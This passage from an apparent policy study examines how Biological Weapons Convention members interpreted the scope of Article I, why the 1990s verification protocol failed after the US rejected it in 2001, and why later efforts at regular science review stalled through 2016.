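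The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this in its 2018 conclusions on treaty interpretation. Conclusion 11 covers conferences of states parties, such as the BWC review conferences. Under it, the effect of a conference decision depends first on the treaty and the rules of procedure. A decision may count as a subsequent agreement if it expresses agreement in substance about what the treaty means, whatever its form and even if delegates adopted it by consensus without a vote. Under other conclusions, such an agreement need not be legally binding to count in interpretation, and parties who agree on a reading are presumed to intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it.

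The scope statements meet this test better than most of what review conferences produce. When members declare that artificial agents "are unequivocally covered by Article I", they are plainly interpreting the article, which they are not doing when they encourage one another to submit information on time. If a government claimed that a synthetic virus was outside the ban because nobody could make one in 1971, its opponents could cite both the ordinary meaning of the text and the consensus against that reading, which the government's own diplomats had joined.

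One complication is that Article 31(3)(a) refers to agreement "between the parties", and only 103 of the 155 member states took part in the 2006 conference. The absent states knew that the conference would review Article I, and none is known to have rejected the result, but their silence is weaker evidence of agreement than participation would have been. No international court has ruled on the point. The United States refused in 2006 to endorse earlier Final Declarations as a group, but this mattered little here because members reaffirmed the important understandings one by one. An understanding also does not expire when a later conference fails to repeat it, as happened in 2001–2002 and 2022.

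*Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes what Article I bans in the words of the 2006 declaration, including the phrases about artificial creation and components, which do not appear in Article I. The page has no legal force, but it suggests that officials treat the broad reading as what the treaty means.

### The ban on use and Iran's amendment

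The same method dealt with a more obvious gap in Article I, which does not mention the use of biological weapons. The negotiators could rely on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans their use in war, but many states had joined the Protocol with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind.

In 1996 members agreed that any use of biological agents or toxins for other than peaceful purposes, "in any way and under any circumstances", is "effectively a violation of Article I". Use is "effectively" a violation because a state cannot use a weapon that it has never developed, acquired or kept, so any state that uses one must already have broken the ban. Members also declared that reservations allowing retaliation with biological weapons were "totally incompatible" with the Convention, and called on governments to withdraw them.

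Iran wanted more, and at the 1996 conference it formally proposed amending both Article I and the treaty's title to mention use. Iraqi forces had attacked Iran with chemical weapons in the 1980s. The proposal was awkward for the other members. If the treaty already banned use, it did not need the amendment, and if they put the amendment to a decision and it failed, somebody might later argue that the treaty permitted use.

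The conference neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. It invited members to send the depositaries their views on whether the Convention "needs to be amended to make clear explicitly" that it effectively prohibits use, wording that largely assumes the Convention already does so. A majority could have called a special conference to decide, but members have never amended the text. They also noted that any use of the amendment procedure should not affect the Convention's universality, presumably because an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it.

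This wording comes closer than any other on scope to what the substitution view predicts. A government had proposed a legally binding amendment, and members adopted an agreed statement on the same subject at the same conference. The statement probably made the amendment easier to set aside. But the amendment would only have added a word to the treaty, with no means of checking compliance, so members gave up very little by preferring the statement. They also returned to the subject later. In 2006 members added that they would condemn hostile use "by anyone at any time", which includes terrorists, and in 2011 Cuba, on behalf of the non-aligned states, proposed another reaffirmation that use was prohibited.

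### Insects

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack on its crops. It alleged that an American government aircraft flying over Matanzas province in October 1996 had released *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that feeds on potatoes, beans and other plants. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to signal the plane's position to a nearby Cuban airliner. In August 1997 members held their first formal consultative meeting under the treaty, in Geneva. Its chairman later reported that they had been unable to reach a definitive conclusion.

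The American defence was about the facts and did not depend on whether the ban covers insects. The ban clearly applies to an insect that carries plague bacteria, since the bacterium is a banned agent and the insect is a way of delivering it. A crop pest is a harder case because it does its damage by eating. Article I covers "microbial or other biological agents", and the word "other" must refer to something besides microbes. In a 1969 resolution, the UN General Assembly had described biological agents of warfare as living organisms "whatever their nature", which favours including insects. But it also described them as causing disease or death and as multiplying in the person, animal or plant attacked, which fits a virus much better than a swarm of insects.

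Two years after Cuba's complaint, governments had still not agreed to define biological agents as more than microbes. In April 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group, where members were negotiating a verification protocol, had a draft definition that began "Microorganisms [or other organisms]". Square brackets in a draft treaty mark words that delegations have not agreed on. They do not prove that anyone was thinking about thrips.

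The review conferences settled part of this in 1996, when members reaffirmed that the ban covers agents "harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans", so it applies to attacks on crops. Members have never adopted an understanding that mentions insects. The better reading is that a pest bred and released to destroy a harvest is an "other biological agent" with no peaceful justification, and the 2006 claim that the Convention is "comprehensive in its scope" supports this. A clear statement on insects would still be useful, but it would not have established what the aircraft released over Matanzas.

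### Microbes that attack materials

Some microbes can break down fuel, plastics or rubber, or speed up the corrosion of metal. Engineers use some of them to clean up oil spills. An army might want to grow such microbes in bulk to ruin an enemy's fuel stores or runways without making anyone ill.

Article I covers this case because it bans biological agents that lack a peaceful justification and does not mention their target. The 1996 paragraph on artificial agents did not mention a target either, because members had put the reference to humans, animals and plants in a separate paragraph. In 2006 they merged the two. The main scope statement now covers all agents regardless of their origin "and whether they affect humans, animals or plants". A government with a fuel-eating bacterium could argue that members had thereby listed every target the ban covers.

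This would be a poor argument, because members inserted the phrase to make clear that the ban extends beyond human disease, and the sentence opens by calling the Convention comprehensive. But the same kind of argument led them to drop the list of sciences, and they still left a short list of victims in the paragraph just before. The 1999 draft definition would have made this problem worse. It covered organisms that harm people, animals or plants, so it would have excluded a bacterium that harmed only machinery.

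Neither doubt comes from new science, since crop pests and metal-corroding bacteria are much older than the treaty. The 2006 sentence settled whether a new technique can take an agent outside the ban, but not what counts as a biological agent or what sort of harm members had in mind.

### What the sentence asks of governments

The sentence does not require governments to do anything. A state can agree that Article I applies to all of biology without passing a law, reporting on a laboratory, assessing a new technique or allowing inspections.

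Members asked more of governments in other understandings in the same 2006 declaration. Under Article III they called for "effective national export controls", a phrase that Sims thinks would have been unacceptable a few years earlier, when many states suspected that such controls were disguised protectionism. They also called for measures to control who can handle dangerous agents. Under Article IV they called for criminal laws to keep agents secure in laboratories and in transit. Nobody checks whether governments do any of this, but a government can at least fail to do it. A sentence about scope gives governments nothing to carry out, which helps to explain why members found it so easy to repeat. At the same conference, members could not agree on regular science review.

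The Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* reports on a meeting of 72 delegates from 30 countries in Warsaw in September 2015. It identifies two separate questions that the 2016 conference would have to consider: whether any new development could enable activities contrary to the treaty, and whether any would fall outside Article I and the additional understandings. The answer to the second question has been practically automatic since 2006. Answering the first requires somebody to study the science, and to do so again as it changes.

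Inspectors would also need the kind of detail that the drafters of 2006 removed. In 1996, when the list of sciences was still growing, members noted that the Ad Hoc Group was considering lists of agents, threshold quantities and types of equipment. Such lists are useful for deciding which laboratories must report their work, because officials need to know whether the rule applies to them, but they are a bad way to define the ban, because a weapons maker can choose something that is not listed. In the Ad Hoc Group's record for April 1999, however, one view was that any definition of the terms in Article I would indirectly amend the Convention, while the opposing view was that verification could not work without one.

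## The attempt to add verification, 1991 to 2001

The dispute over definitions was part of an effort to give the Convention a way of checking whether states comply. Members started that effort at the 1991 review conference, and it collapsed in the summer of 2001. They also reaffirmed the scope of Article I in 1991 and 1996, so the decade is a good test of whether such statements hinder action.

### The expert study

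Many governments wanted the 1991 conference to open negotiations on a binding agreement. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), the United States blocked this because it thought no international body could verify compliance with the BWC. It agreed only to a technical study by government experts. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the group, which became known as VEREX, short for "verification experts".

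VEREX met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Members had asked it to find measures for determining whether a state held agents of types and in quantities with no peaceful justification, which is the test in Article I. The experts therefore had to work out whether anyone could check a ban based on purpose.

The experts examined 21 possible verification measures. Some would work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, collecting data on exports, taking satellite photographs and requiring states to declare their facilities. Others would need people on site to interview staff, look at equipment, audit records, take samples or carry out medical examinations. For each one, they considered how much it would reveal, whether it could tell banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and how it might affect research and trade secrets.

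The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) found that no single measure could show whether a state was complying. Combinations looked better, and the experts most often suggested combining declarations with other measures. For example, if a plant had declared that it made only liquid vaccine, an inspector who found equipment for drying and milling bacteria would have good reason to ask questions. The group concluded, "from the scientific and technical standpoint", that some of the measures would help to strengthen the Convention.

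Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive, and thinks that VEREX mainly gave supporters of a protocol something to do until American policy changed. The conclusion is cautious, but the report also contains some practical evidence. The Netherlands and Canada had tried out an inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had done the same at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. Two friendly trials can't show that inspections would detect cheating, but they are relevant to the fear that inspectors would steal a company's methods.

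### The mandate of 1994

American policy changed under President Clinton. Ward reports that the new administration also doubted whether anyone could verify the ban, but thought a protocol could deter violations by making biological work more open. In September 1994, members held a special conference on the VEREX report and created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement.

The group's mandate had four parts: measures to promote compliance, confidence-building measures, definitions of terms and "objective criteria", and peaceful cooperation under Article X. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the mandate's requirement that compliance measures be "reliable, cost effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible". A measure that reliably finds hidden weapons work usually has to be intrusive, so the goals of reliability and minimal intrusion conflicted from the start.

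In Ward's account, Western governments cared mainly about compliance. Russia demanded the part on definitions as a condition for negotiating, and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on the part on cooperation. Every government could then block the whole protocol until it was satisfied with the part it cared about.

Pearson reports that every state that spoke in the general debate at the 1996 review conference supported the Ad Hoc Group, and the Final Declaration that added "genome studies" and "components" to the scope statement also encouraged the group to start work on a treaty text. The United States and the European Union wanted the group to be told to finish by 1998, but Russia, India, Pakistan, Indonesia and Bangladesh were among those opposed, and members could not agree. South Africa also failed to get the main elements of a protocol written into the declaration.

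From 1997 the group negotiated over a "rolling text", a draft that included every delegation's rival wording in square brackets. It still had about 1,400 brackets in early 2001 (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). On 30 March Tóth, who chaired this group too, issued a complete 210-page compromise text and told delegates that he meant it to make all of them unhappy.

### How the protocol would have worked

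Tóth's draft began with declarations. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, each state would first have described any offensive weapons programme it had run since 1946 and its recent defensive work. By 30 April each year it would then have declared its biodefence programme and the facilities most relevant to the treaty, including all laboratories with the highest level of containment. Laboratories one level down would have counted only if they were larger than 100 square metres and did certain kinds of work, such as producing vaccines or genetically modifying an agent on the protocol's list.

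A government that ignored these duties would have lost some of its rights. If its annual declaration was six months late, it could no longer have read other members' declarations (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001, *The Composite Protocol Text*). Further penalties could have included the loss of its vote.

Staff of a new organisation would then have visited some of the declared facilities, making no more than 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 of these would have gone to facilities chosen at random, with at most seven in any one country. The host would have had 14 days' notice and would have decided how much the team, of up to four people, could see. Only the host could have operated the team's cameras. Other visits would have helped governments that asked for advice on matters such as preparing declarations.

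If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, another member or the organisation's director-general could have asked the government that made it for an explanation. The government would have had 20 days to reply. If letters and a meeting did not settle the matter, the director-general could have suggested that the government invite a visit. If it had not done so within 21 days, the 51-member Executive Council could have voted to send a team anyway.

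Members could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. A facility investigation, in which up to 25 people could spend 84 hours at a suspect site, would have needed a simple majority of the council members voting. So would an investigation of a suspicious disease outbreak in another country. An investigation of an alleged attack would have gone ahead unless the council voted to stop it, which would have taken a three-quarters majority if the alleged attack was on the requesting state's own territory.

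The organisation would have had about 250 staff in The Hague or Geneva. A conference of all its members would normally have met once a year, and the Executive Council could have taken urgent cases to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council.

If these rules had applied during the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1979, the United States could have asked for a field investigation, and the Soviet Union could not have vetoed it. The Soviet government could still have limited what investigators saw inside the military facility, because the host had the final say on access. But Meselson's team later traced the anthrax to that facility without going inside. Investigators might have done the same in 1979 if a majority of the council had voted to send them and the Soviet government had let them enter the city and talk to witnesses.

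### Why the United States rejected it

The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft "even with changes". USINFO, the State Department's information service, published the full speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley's main argument was that there were too many potentially relevant biological sites to inspect effectively. A chemical weapons inspectorate can concentrate on a limited number of plants, because economics restricts where companies make the ingredients, and toxic, corrosive materials require recognisable equipment. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley put the number of potentially relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands. States would declare what Mahley considered an almost random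 selection of these, and visitors would see a random sample of that selection. Most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons.

The arithmetic supports part of this. If a country declared a thousand facilities, seven random visits a year would take more than 140 years to cover them all.

Mahley also thought the visits would do harm. The capacity of a fermentation plant can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. A company could conceal these details, but this might make it look guilty and give competitors or hostile governments an excuse for accusations. The United States also had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and feared that declarations and visits would expose its weak points.

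American drug companies shared the concern about trade secrets, and their trade association opposed routine visits. Tóth had tried to meet this objection in his draft by exempting certain production plants, including those that make drugs and antibiotics, from random visits until at least the protocol's first review conference. But the exemption also strengthened Mahley's other complaint, that the system would miss too much.

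Other objections concerned the politics of the talks. Some developing countries wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Mahley said the United States would never accept this. Tóth's text did not require it, but the countries had not dropped the demand. Mahley also doubted that the Senate would approve the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that a State Department official said the American review had found 37 problems.

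### The replies

Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in the title of *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). Two weeks before the announcement, James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had told a House subcommittee that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would improve American security (USINFO, 2001). The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control treaties, warned that rejection would be "a stunning mistake", noting that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had just testified that 13 countries were seeking biological weapons.

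The two sides disagreed mainly about what verification had to achieve. Mahley judged the protocol by whether it would uncover or deter a secret programme. Its supporters expected the random visits only to check declarations and encourage governments to make them accurately. Pearson and colleagues thought declarations, visits and questions would build confidence over several years, while investigations would deal with serious suspicions. On this view, a visit to an honest laboratory in Sweden is useful because it helps the organisation learn what normal work looks like.

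Both sides of the verification debate could cite Iraq. Pearson notes that by October 1995 UN inspectors had established that Iraq had produced large quantities of biological agents and put them into weapons. This showed that inspectors can expose a biological programme. But the UN teams needed about four years to do it, even in a country that had just lost a war and with far wider powers than Tóth's draft would have given any inspectors.

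Mahley was probably right that the random visits had little chance of finding a hidden weapons plant. But this was a weaker reason to reject the whole protocol than to reject the visits, because the protocol also provided for investigations without a Security Council veto, which members had wanted since before the treaty existed. The United States offered no equivalent to these investigations at the time. Mahley promised new ideas within months, and at a press conference suggested a stronger Australia Group, codes of ethics and a better response to disease outbreaks.

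American officials also disagreed about whether the Clinton administration would have made the same decision. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that it probably would have. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

### Whether other governments would have stopped it

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, and he thinks Russia was the main problem. In 1995 Russia proposed defining more than a dozen of the Convention's terms. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed threshold quantities for dangerous agents, and a laboratory that held less than the threshold would be presumed to comply. This would have weakened the ban, which applies to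 any quantity. Ward believes Russia wanted legal protection for continuing weapons work.

At first Russia also wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to be able to authorise investigations of suspected violations. It opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks. During the talks its delegates revived the story that tainted meat had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk, although Yeltsin had already admitted otherwise.

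Several other governments disliked Tóth's text in the spring of 2001. Rissanen reports that China called its treatment of visits, investigations and exports one-sided. Iran and Libya objected to the rules for bringing the protocol into force. Pakistan and Cuba wanted a way to challenge countries that refused to sell them biological equipment. Russia found "a number of unacceptable positions" in the text and still wanted more definitions. The European Union supported the text but regretted that it required states to declare only some of their biodefence work.

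These reservations were serious, but the evidence from the last months of the talks does not support Ward's confidence. By mid-May some forty countries had backed the text, and even the sceptics had begun to discuss its details. On the day Mahley rejected the protocol, India's ambassador said in Sood (2001), *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, that he expected the July session to conclude one. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. Some governments may have found it easier to support the text once they expected Washington to reject it, and American policy reviewers had recommended rejection well before July. Russia, China or Iran might have blocked the final text, but the United States rejected it before any of them had to decide.

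Most of the other governments were unwilling to continue without the United States. They could in principle have tried to adopt the protocol without it, outside the consensus process, since the protocol needed 65 ratifications to enter into force and no single country's was essential. Delegations then failed to agree even on a report of the session's work, because they could not settle whether to blame the United States.

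### What part the scope of Article I played

These events offer little support for the strong form of the substitution view, which holds that reaffirmations of scope reduced the pressure for action. Members set up VEREX at a conference that reaffirmed the scope of Article I, and backed the negotiations at the next conference, which broadened the scope statement. Mahley's reasons for rejecting the protocol did not include the argument that Article I already covered new science.

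Mahley used the idea of flexible scope for a different purpose, to oppose proposals that would narrow the ban by "fixing the meaning of terms". He argued that members needed flexibility to keep up with technology. His concern was reasonable, because one bracketed definition in the negotiating text published by the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties (1999) described "hostile purposes" as the use of biological weapons by a state. If members had adopted it, someone could have argued that a device built for terrorists was not designed for hostile purposes.

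But Tóth's draft had already dealt with this. It defined biological weapons in the words of Article I, left "biological agents", "toxins" and "hostile purposes" undefined, and stated that its definitions applied only to the protocol's own measures. Mahley's complaint was therefore about what other delegations had asked for and gave no reason to reject the draft. Protecting the flexible ban had taken up negotiating time, since definitions were still among the six main unresolved subjects in May 2001, but it was not why the protocol failed.

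The weak form of the substitution view gets slightly more support. At the press conference after his speech, Mahley said that the lack of a protocol "does not relieve" any of the 143 members of their obligations, as USINFO (2001) reported. He was using the existing ban to reassure people about the failure to add verification, but he was referring to the treaty itself, not to any declaration on new science. In 1996 the British minister David Davis had described an earlier complacency, a general perception that "the biological weapons problem was solved". He mentioned it to demand verification, and did not blame the review conferences for it.

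The review conference that opened in November 2001 is another test of the strong form. *Return to Geneva* (Pearson and Sims, 2002) reports that the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate two hours before the conference was due to finish. The conference adjourned for almost a year, and then agreed only to hold annual meetings on five topics. It adopted no Final Declaration, and the supporters of verification gained nothing from the lack of one. This is only modest evidence against the strong form, because the same American opposition prevented both the declaration and the protocol. But demands for a binding agreement continued, and European, Latin American and Caribbean leaders repeated theirs at a summit in May 2002.

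The purpose test itself did make verification harder, apart from any declaration about it. VEREX had found that some measures could not, on their own, distinguish banned from permitted work. Its members also recorded that many measures would need agreed lists of agents, which were hard to draw up. Still, the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a treaty can have both a flexible ban and the machinery to enforce it.

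### The comparison with chemical weapons

That treaty, which entered into force in 1997, also defines its weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical is banned unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities that fit that use. The treaty also lists some chemicals in schedules, but these determine only what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it.

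This arrangement combines a flexible ban with fixed rules for inspectors. The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, has an inspectorate and a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. Tóth's protocol used the same method. It listed agents to help decide which facilities to declare, and stated that the list was not exhaustive. So a broad ban and verification are legally compatible. But Mahley's practical objection remains, because inspecting thousands of biological laboratories could be much harder than inspecting chemical plants.

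Inspectors do not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But OPCW staff kept finding gaps in its declaration, and investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

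Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because industry uses it widely, for instance to treat drinking water. The purpose test made its use as a weapon illegal, and the OPCW's investigators established who had used it. Both were needed for an official finding, and even together they could not stop the attacks. But the finding came within a few years, whereas the facts about Sverdlovsk depended on a confession and a team of visiting scholars.

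The Novichok agents show that treaty members can also neglect a weapon that a broad ban covers. Soviet chemists developed these nerve agents in secret, and a Russian chemist revealed their existence in 1992. Before the chemical treaty's 2013 review conference, the Scientific Advisory Board noted that the treaty's definition would cover any chemical that could be used as a weapon, but said it had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed. In 2018 attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Members added Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019, 27 years after they were first publicly disclosed.

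The attack was illegal even without the listing. But until the listing took effect, states did not have to declare these agents as scheduled chemicals, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for them. The board's statement could be read as an example of substitution, in which broad coverage made a gap in the lists seem less urgent. But the board's stated reason was a lack of information, and governments that knew more were reluctant to publicise the chemistry.

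### The measure members did adopt

BWC members had to rely on confidence-building measures (CBMs). The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) traces these to the 1986 review conference, where members agreed to exchange information every year. The first returns were due in October 1987. Members expanded the CBMs in 1991, and in 2011 they simplified the forms and dropped the one on contacts between scientists.

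Each government now reports its highest-security laboratories, its biodefence programme, unusual outbreaks of disease, its policy on publishing research, its relevant laws, any past weapons or defence programmes, and its vaccine factories. If nothing has changed, it can tick a box to say so. Tóth's protocol would have required much of this information. It would also have let other members insist on an answer if a return looked wrong, and penalised governments that sent nothing.

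The share of members submitting confidence-building returns has risen slowly, from about a third in 2006 to 57 per cent by September 2025. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024) found doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and little analysis of what they contain.

Sims asked in *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* whether CBMs could become "a functional substitute for verification". So far they have not. They can help honest governments explain themselves, and a false return might later embarrass a government if other evidence came out. But a state with a secret weapons programme can leave it off the form. The Soviet programme continued for more than four years after the first returns were due.

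Members could make the returns more useful without a new treaty, but they have struggled to do even this. In 2006 the European Union and twelve Latin American countries wanted annual meetings to discuss CBMs. The United States opposed this, and Sims thinks it probably feared new commitments. It proposed a working group at the review conference instead, which other delegations opposed. Algeria then blocked a further procedural step. None of these disputes was about the scope of the ban. CBW Events reported that diplomats were still discussing in 2024 whether the support unit should assess the returns, whether members should review one another's, and how to deal with questions about them.

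### The endorsement that the United States refused

By 2006 governments had stopped fighting over verification, though their positions had not changed. The European Union and its partners, 36 states in all, still wanted it in the long term. The non-aligned states wanted a binding agreement sooner, and the United States believed the BWC could not be verified. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate still existed, but nobody tried to revive or abolish it.

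Masood Khan, the Pakistani diplomat who presided over the 2006 review conference, hoped to restore agreement by building on members' earlier understandings. In an interview in the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006), he said members should briefly reaffirm these and state that the Convention applied to all relevant scientific developments. He then proposed the line about "enduring value" that the United States had removed.

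The United States objected to passages such as one from 1996, in which members recognized that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention". The conference replaced Khan's line with a vaguer reference to Article XII, which gives it the authority to review the treaty. It then reaffirmed the most important understandings one at a time, leaving out those on verification.

In 2006 members kept the language on scope from their earlier declarations but dropped the language on verification. A reader who didn't know the history could easily miss that members had once agreed on the value of checking compliance. But the scope statement did not cause the omission. The United States had openly opposed verification for five years, and would have had even more reason to object to the old sentence if it had been proposed alone. Verification did not return to the members' formal agenda until 2022,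 when they made it one of the subjects of the Working Group whose sessions CBW Events reports.

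## Science review and research oversight, 2002 to 2021

After the protocol failed in 2001, governments that wanted a stronger Convention turned to measures that would cost less and intrude less. Two that kept coming up over the next twenty years were regular science review and research oversight, or rules for legitimate research that could be misused. Neither would have required foreign inspections of laboratories, but by 2021 members had no permanent arrangement for science review and no binding rules on research.

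These failures test the substitution view better than the defeat of verification does. The United States openly opposed verification and gave its reasons, so its opposition can explain that defeat without any reference to declarations about scope. Science review had almost no open opponents. If governments ever treated a statement that Article I covers all new science as a substitute for studying that science, the evidence should appear in the record of science review.

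### Reviewing science on paper

Article XII requires review conferences to take new science into account but doesn't specify how. For the first thirty years, members relied mostly on written accounts of recent developments, which a few governments prepared before each conference and delegates received as a background document. Revill and colleagues list five contributing governments in 1980, seven in 1986, nine in 1991, seven in 1996, five in 2001 and ten in 2006. Only Britain, Sweden and the United States contributed every time.

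Revill and colleagues describe discussion of the papers as limited, and Sims complained that delegations used their scientific advisers as little in 2006 as they had in 1980. Zanders and Nixdorff (2006) point out in *Enforcing non-proliferation* that the 2001–2002 conference did not assess science at all. The 2006 conference therefore had three weeks to review ten years of biology, along with the rest of its agenda.

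The background document on science improved in 2011. The Convention's support unit wrote an overview, a global network of science academies added another, and members could read the ten national submissions in full, which they could not do in 2006. But the conference president told delegates that the background papers had no official status as input to their work. Pearson and Sims, in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, thought this unfortunate because the previous conference had expressly instructed this one to take new science into account, and the paper on science was the obvious place to start.

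Even a better background paper would have been only part of a review. If a technique for making DNA becomes much cheaper, a paper can report the fall in price. A standing panel could also assess whether the change helps a weapons maker, recommend that companies check who is ordering DNA from them, and find out two years later how many do. Members had nobody to take these later steps, and a conference that meets every five years is poorly suited to them.

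### The recurrent topics of 2006

The obvious remedy was to discuss science every year. Members had started holding annual meetings in 2003, but these almost did not happen. In September 2002 John Bolton, then the senior American official for arms control, opposed any multilateral meetings under the Convention between review conferences, until allied governments persuaded him otherwise. The programme that members accepted that November covered five topics, including national laws and codes of conduct for scientists, but not science review.

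In 2006 several groups of governments proposed a list of "recurrent topics" that every annual meeting would discuss. By 6 December, two days before the conference ended, the list had five entries: treaty membership, national implementation, scientific developments, confidence-building measures, and coordination with other international bodies. Delegates deleted the list in the final negotiations. The same conference adopted the sentence extending Article I to all relevant science.

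Guthrie (2007), in *A New Lease of Life*, reports only that delegations disagreed about what should count as a recurring topic. Sims does not say who objected in *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* either. The United States is the most likely objector. It had agreed to another round of annual meetings only after intensive European lobbying, would not let those meetings take decisions, and opposed putting confidence-building measures on their agenda. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and other delegations may have objected to other items on the list.

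Under the compromise, annual meetings could discuss "comprehensive implementation of the Convention". When asked what this meant, delegates essentially listed the topics that had just come off the agenda. They could still bring up science, but nobody had to prepare for it or report on it. Sims predicted that the work would at best get done "in the margins of another intersessional topic".

Members declared that the ban covered all of science and, in the same three weeks, declined to review science regularly. The timing seems to count against the adaptation view, but the way they negotiated makes a direct connection between the two decisions unlikely. A Romanian ambassador, Doru Costea, coordinated the text on Articles I to IV, while an Indian ambassador, Jayant Prasad, handled the topics for annual meetings. Members also dropped science review as part of a package, along with four subjects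 unrelated to the scope sentence. Neither Guthrie nor Sims reports any delegation arguing that the sentence made science review unnecessary.

People who wanted more action also wanted the declaration. Shortly before the conference, Zanders described reaffirming the scope of the ban as the first step and agreeing on an agenda for the following years as the next.

The new sentence may have had a less direct effect. While the declaration still named particular sciences, each conference had some reason to ask which ones to add, and in 2001 Pearson's workshop put that question to experts field by field. The change was good legal drafting, but after 2006 nobody needed to ask, and diplomats lost one of the few occasions on which they had to think about proteomics or nanotechnology by name. Nobody appears to have intended this, and deciding whether to add a word to a list was never much of a review.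 Still, this loss is the best argument that the scope sentence made the science easier to neglect.

### Four years of standing discussion

In 2011 members made science a standing item for the annual meetings of 2012 to 2015, having failed to do so in 2006. Each year had a theme, such as tools for reading, making and analysing DNA in 2012 and the technology for producing and dispersing biological agents in 2015. Experts discussed the theme for part of a week in the summer, and diplomats returned to it in December. The summer week also covered two other standing items, on international cooperation and national implementation, and a further topic that changed every two years.

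These meetings could not decide anything on behalf of the membership. Their mandate, reprinted in the report of the 2015 Meeting of Experts (United Nations, 2015), required consensus for any conclusion and left further action to the 2016 review conference. So if experts had given an urgent warning in the summer of 2012, members could not have acted on it together for more than four years unless they called a special conference. Britain and France had anticipated this problem in 2006 and proposed, on behalf of the European Union, that annual meetings be able to take decisions when everyone agreed, but the United States would not accept even that.

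Members also failed to give the support unit more staff to prepare the discussions. On the last day of the 2011 conference, a few European governments rejected a modest budget increase, which ended a plan to expand the unit from three staff to five. Zanders later blamed Spain and called its veto incomprehensible because the European Union had agreed to support the increase.

### The failure of 2016

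Before the 2016 conference, the prospects for a science review looked good. Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee. The United States, Britain and Spain wrote papers on how a review should work, as did Finland, Norway and Sweden jointly, and Iran also submitted a paper on the subject. After the preparatory meeting in August, the BWPP (2016), a network of non-governmental organisations that follows the treaty, rated the chances of developing these ideas as high but warned that the need for consensus could hinder this. According to the United Nations, the United States asked in the autumn for "a more effective intersessional programme focused on practical steps".

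The conference left members with less than they already had. They ended the summer meetings of experts, their forum for discussing science since 2012, and kept a yearly meeting of member states but gave it no programme. According to Zanders's account, published on the closing day, 25 November, and reposted as Arms Control Law's *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document* (2016), hopes of a meaningful agreement rose around midday but had gone by four in the afternoon, and for a while even the survival of the support unit was in doubt.

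Members did adopt a Final Declaration, including the usual statement on scope. As in 2006, they agreed on the declaration but not on the practical measure, although this time it is clear who blocked the measure.

Hart, in *Biological arms control*, reports that Iran blocked consensus. It insisted that members agree to negotiate compliance measures, building partly on the abandoned protocol, and would not support another programme of talks. The reasoning is that a substantive programme would make governments comfortable with the status quo. Diplomats would have meetings to attend and ministers could cite the talks as evidence of action, so the pressure for a binding agreement would fade.

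Iran was making the substitution argument, that weak measures relieve the pressure for strong ones, but about talks rather than statements about scope. The argument has some force, because members had been talking since 2003 without getting any closer to a binding agreement, and the United States had accepted the talks because they could not turn into negotiations.

If the talks had been holding back negotiations, as this argument held, stopping them should have helped negotiations to start, but none did. IDSA (2016), an Indian defence research institute, judged that the conference left members "enduring a status-quo that threatens grave irrelevance". The government that objected to the status quo had therefore helped to preserve it in a poorer form, without the expert meetings. One year is a short test, but the United States had no more reason to accept a protocol after the meetings stopped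 than before.

Iran may also have had other motives. Zanders suggested that it may only have wanted to antagonise the United States. According to Hart, it also insisted on closing meetings to non-governmental organisations and some other observers, which would not bring a protocol closer. Many non-aligned countries also wanted a binding agreement, but several of them criticised Iran in their closing statements without naming it. They had lost the package's offers of practical help with biology. Zanders could not remember so much direct criticism of a fellow member at any of the four review conferences he had attended.

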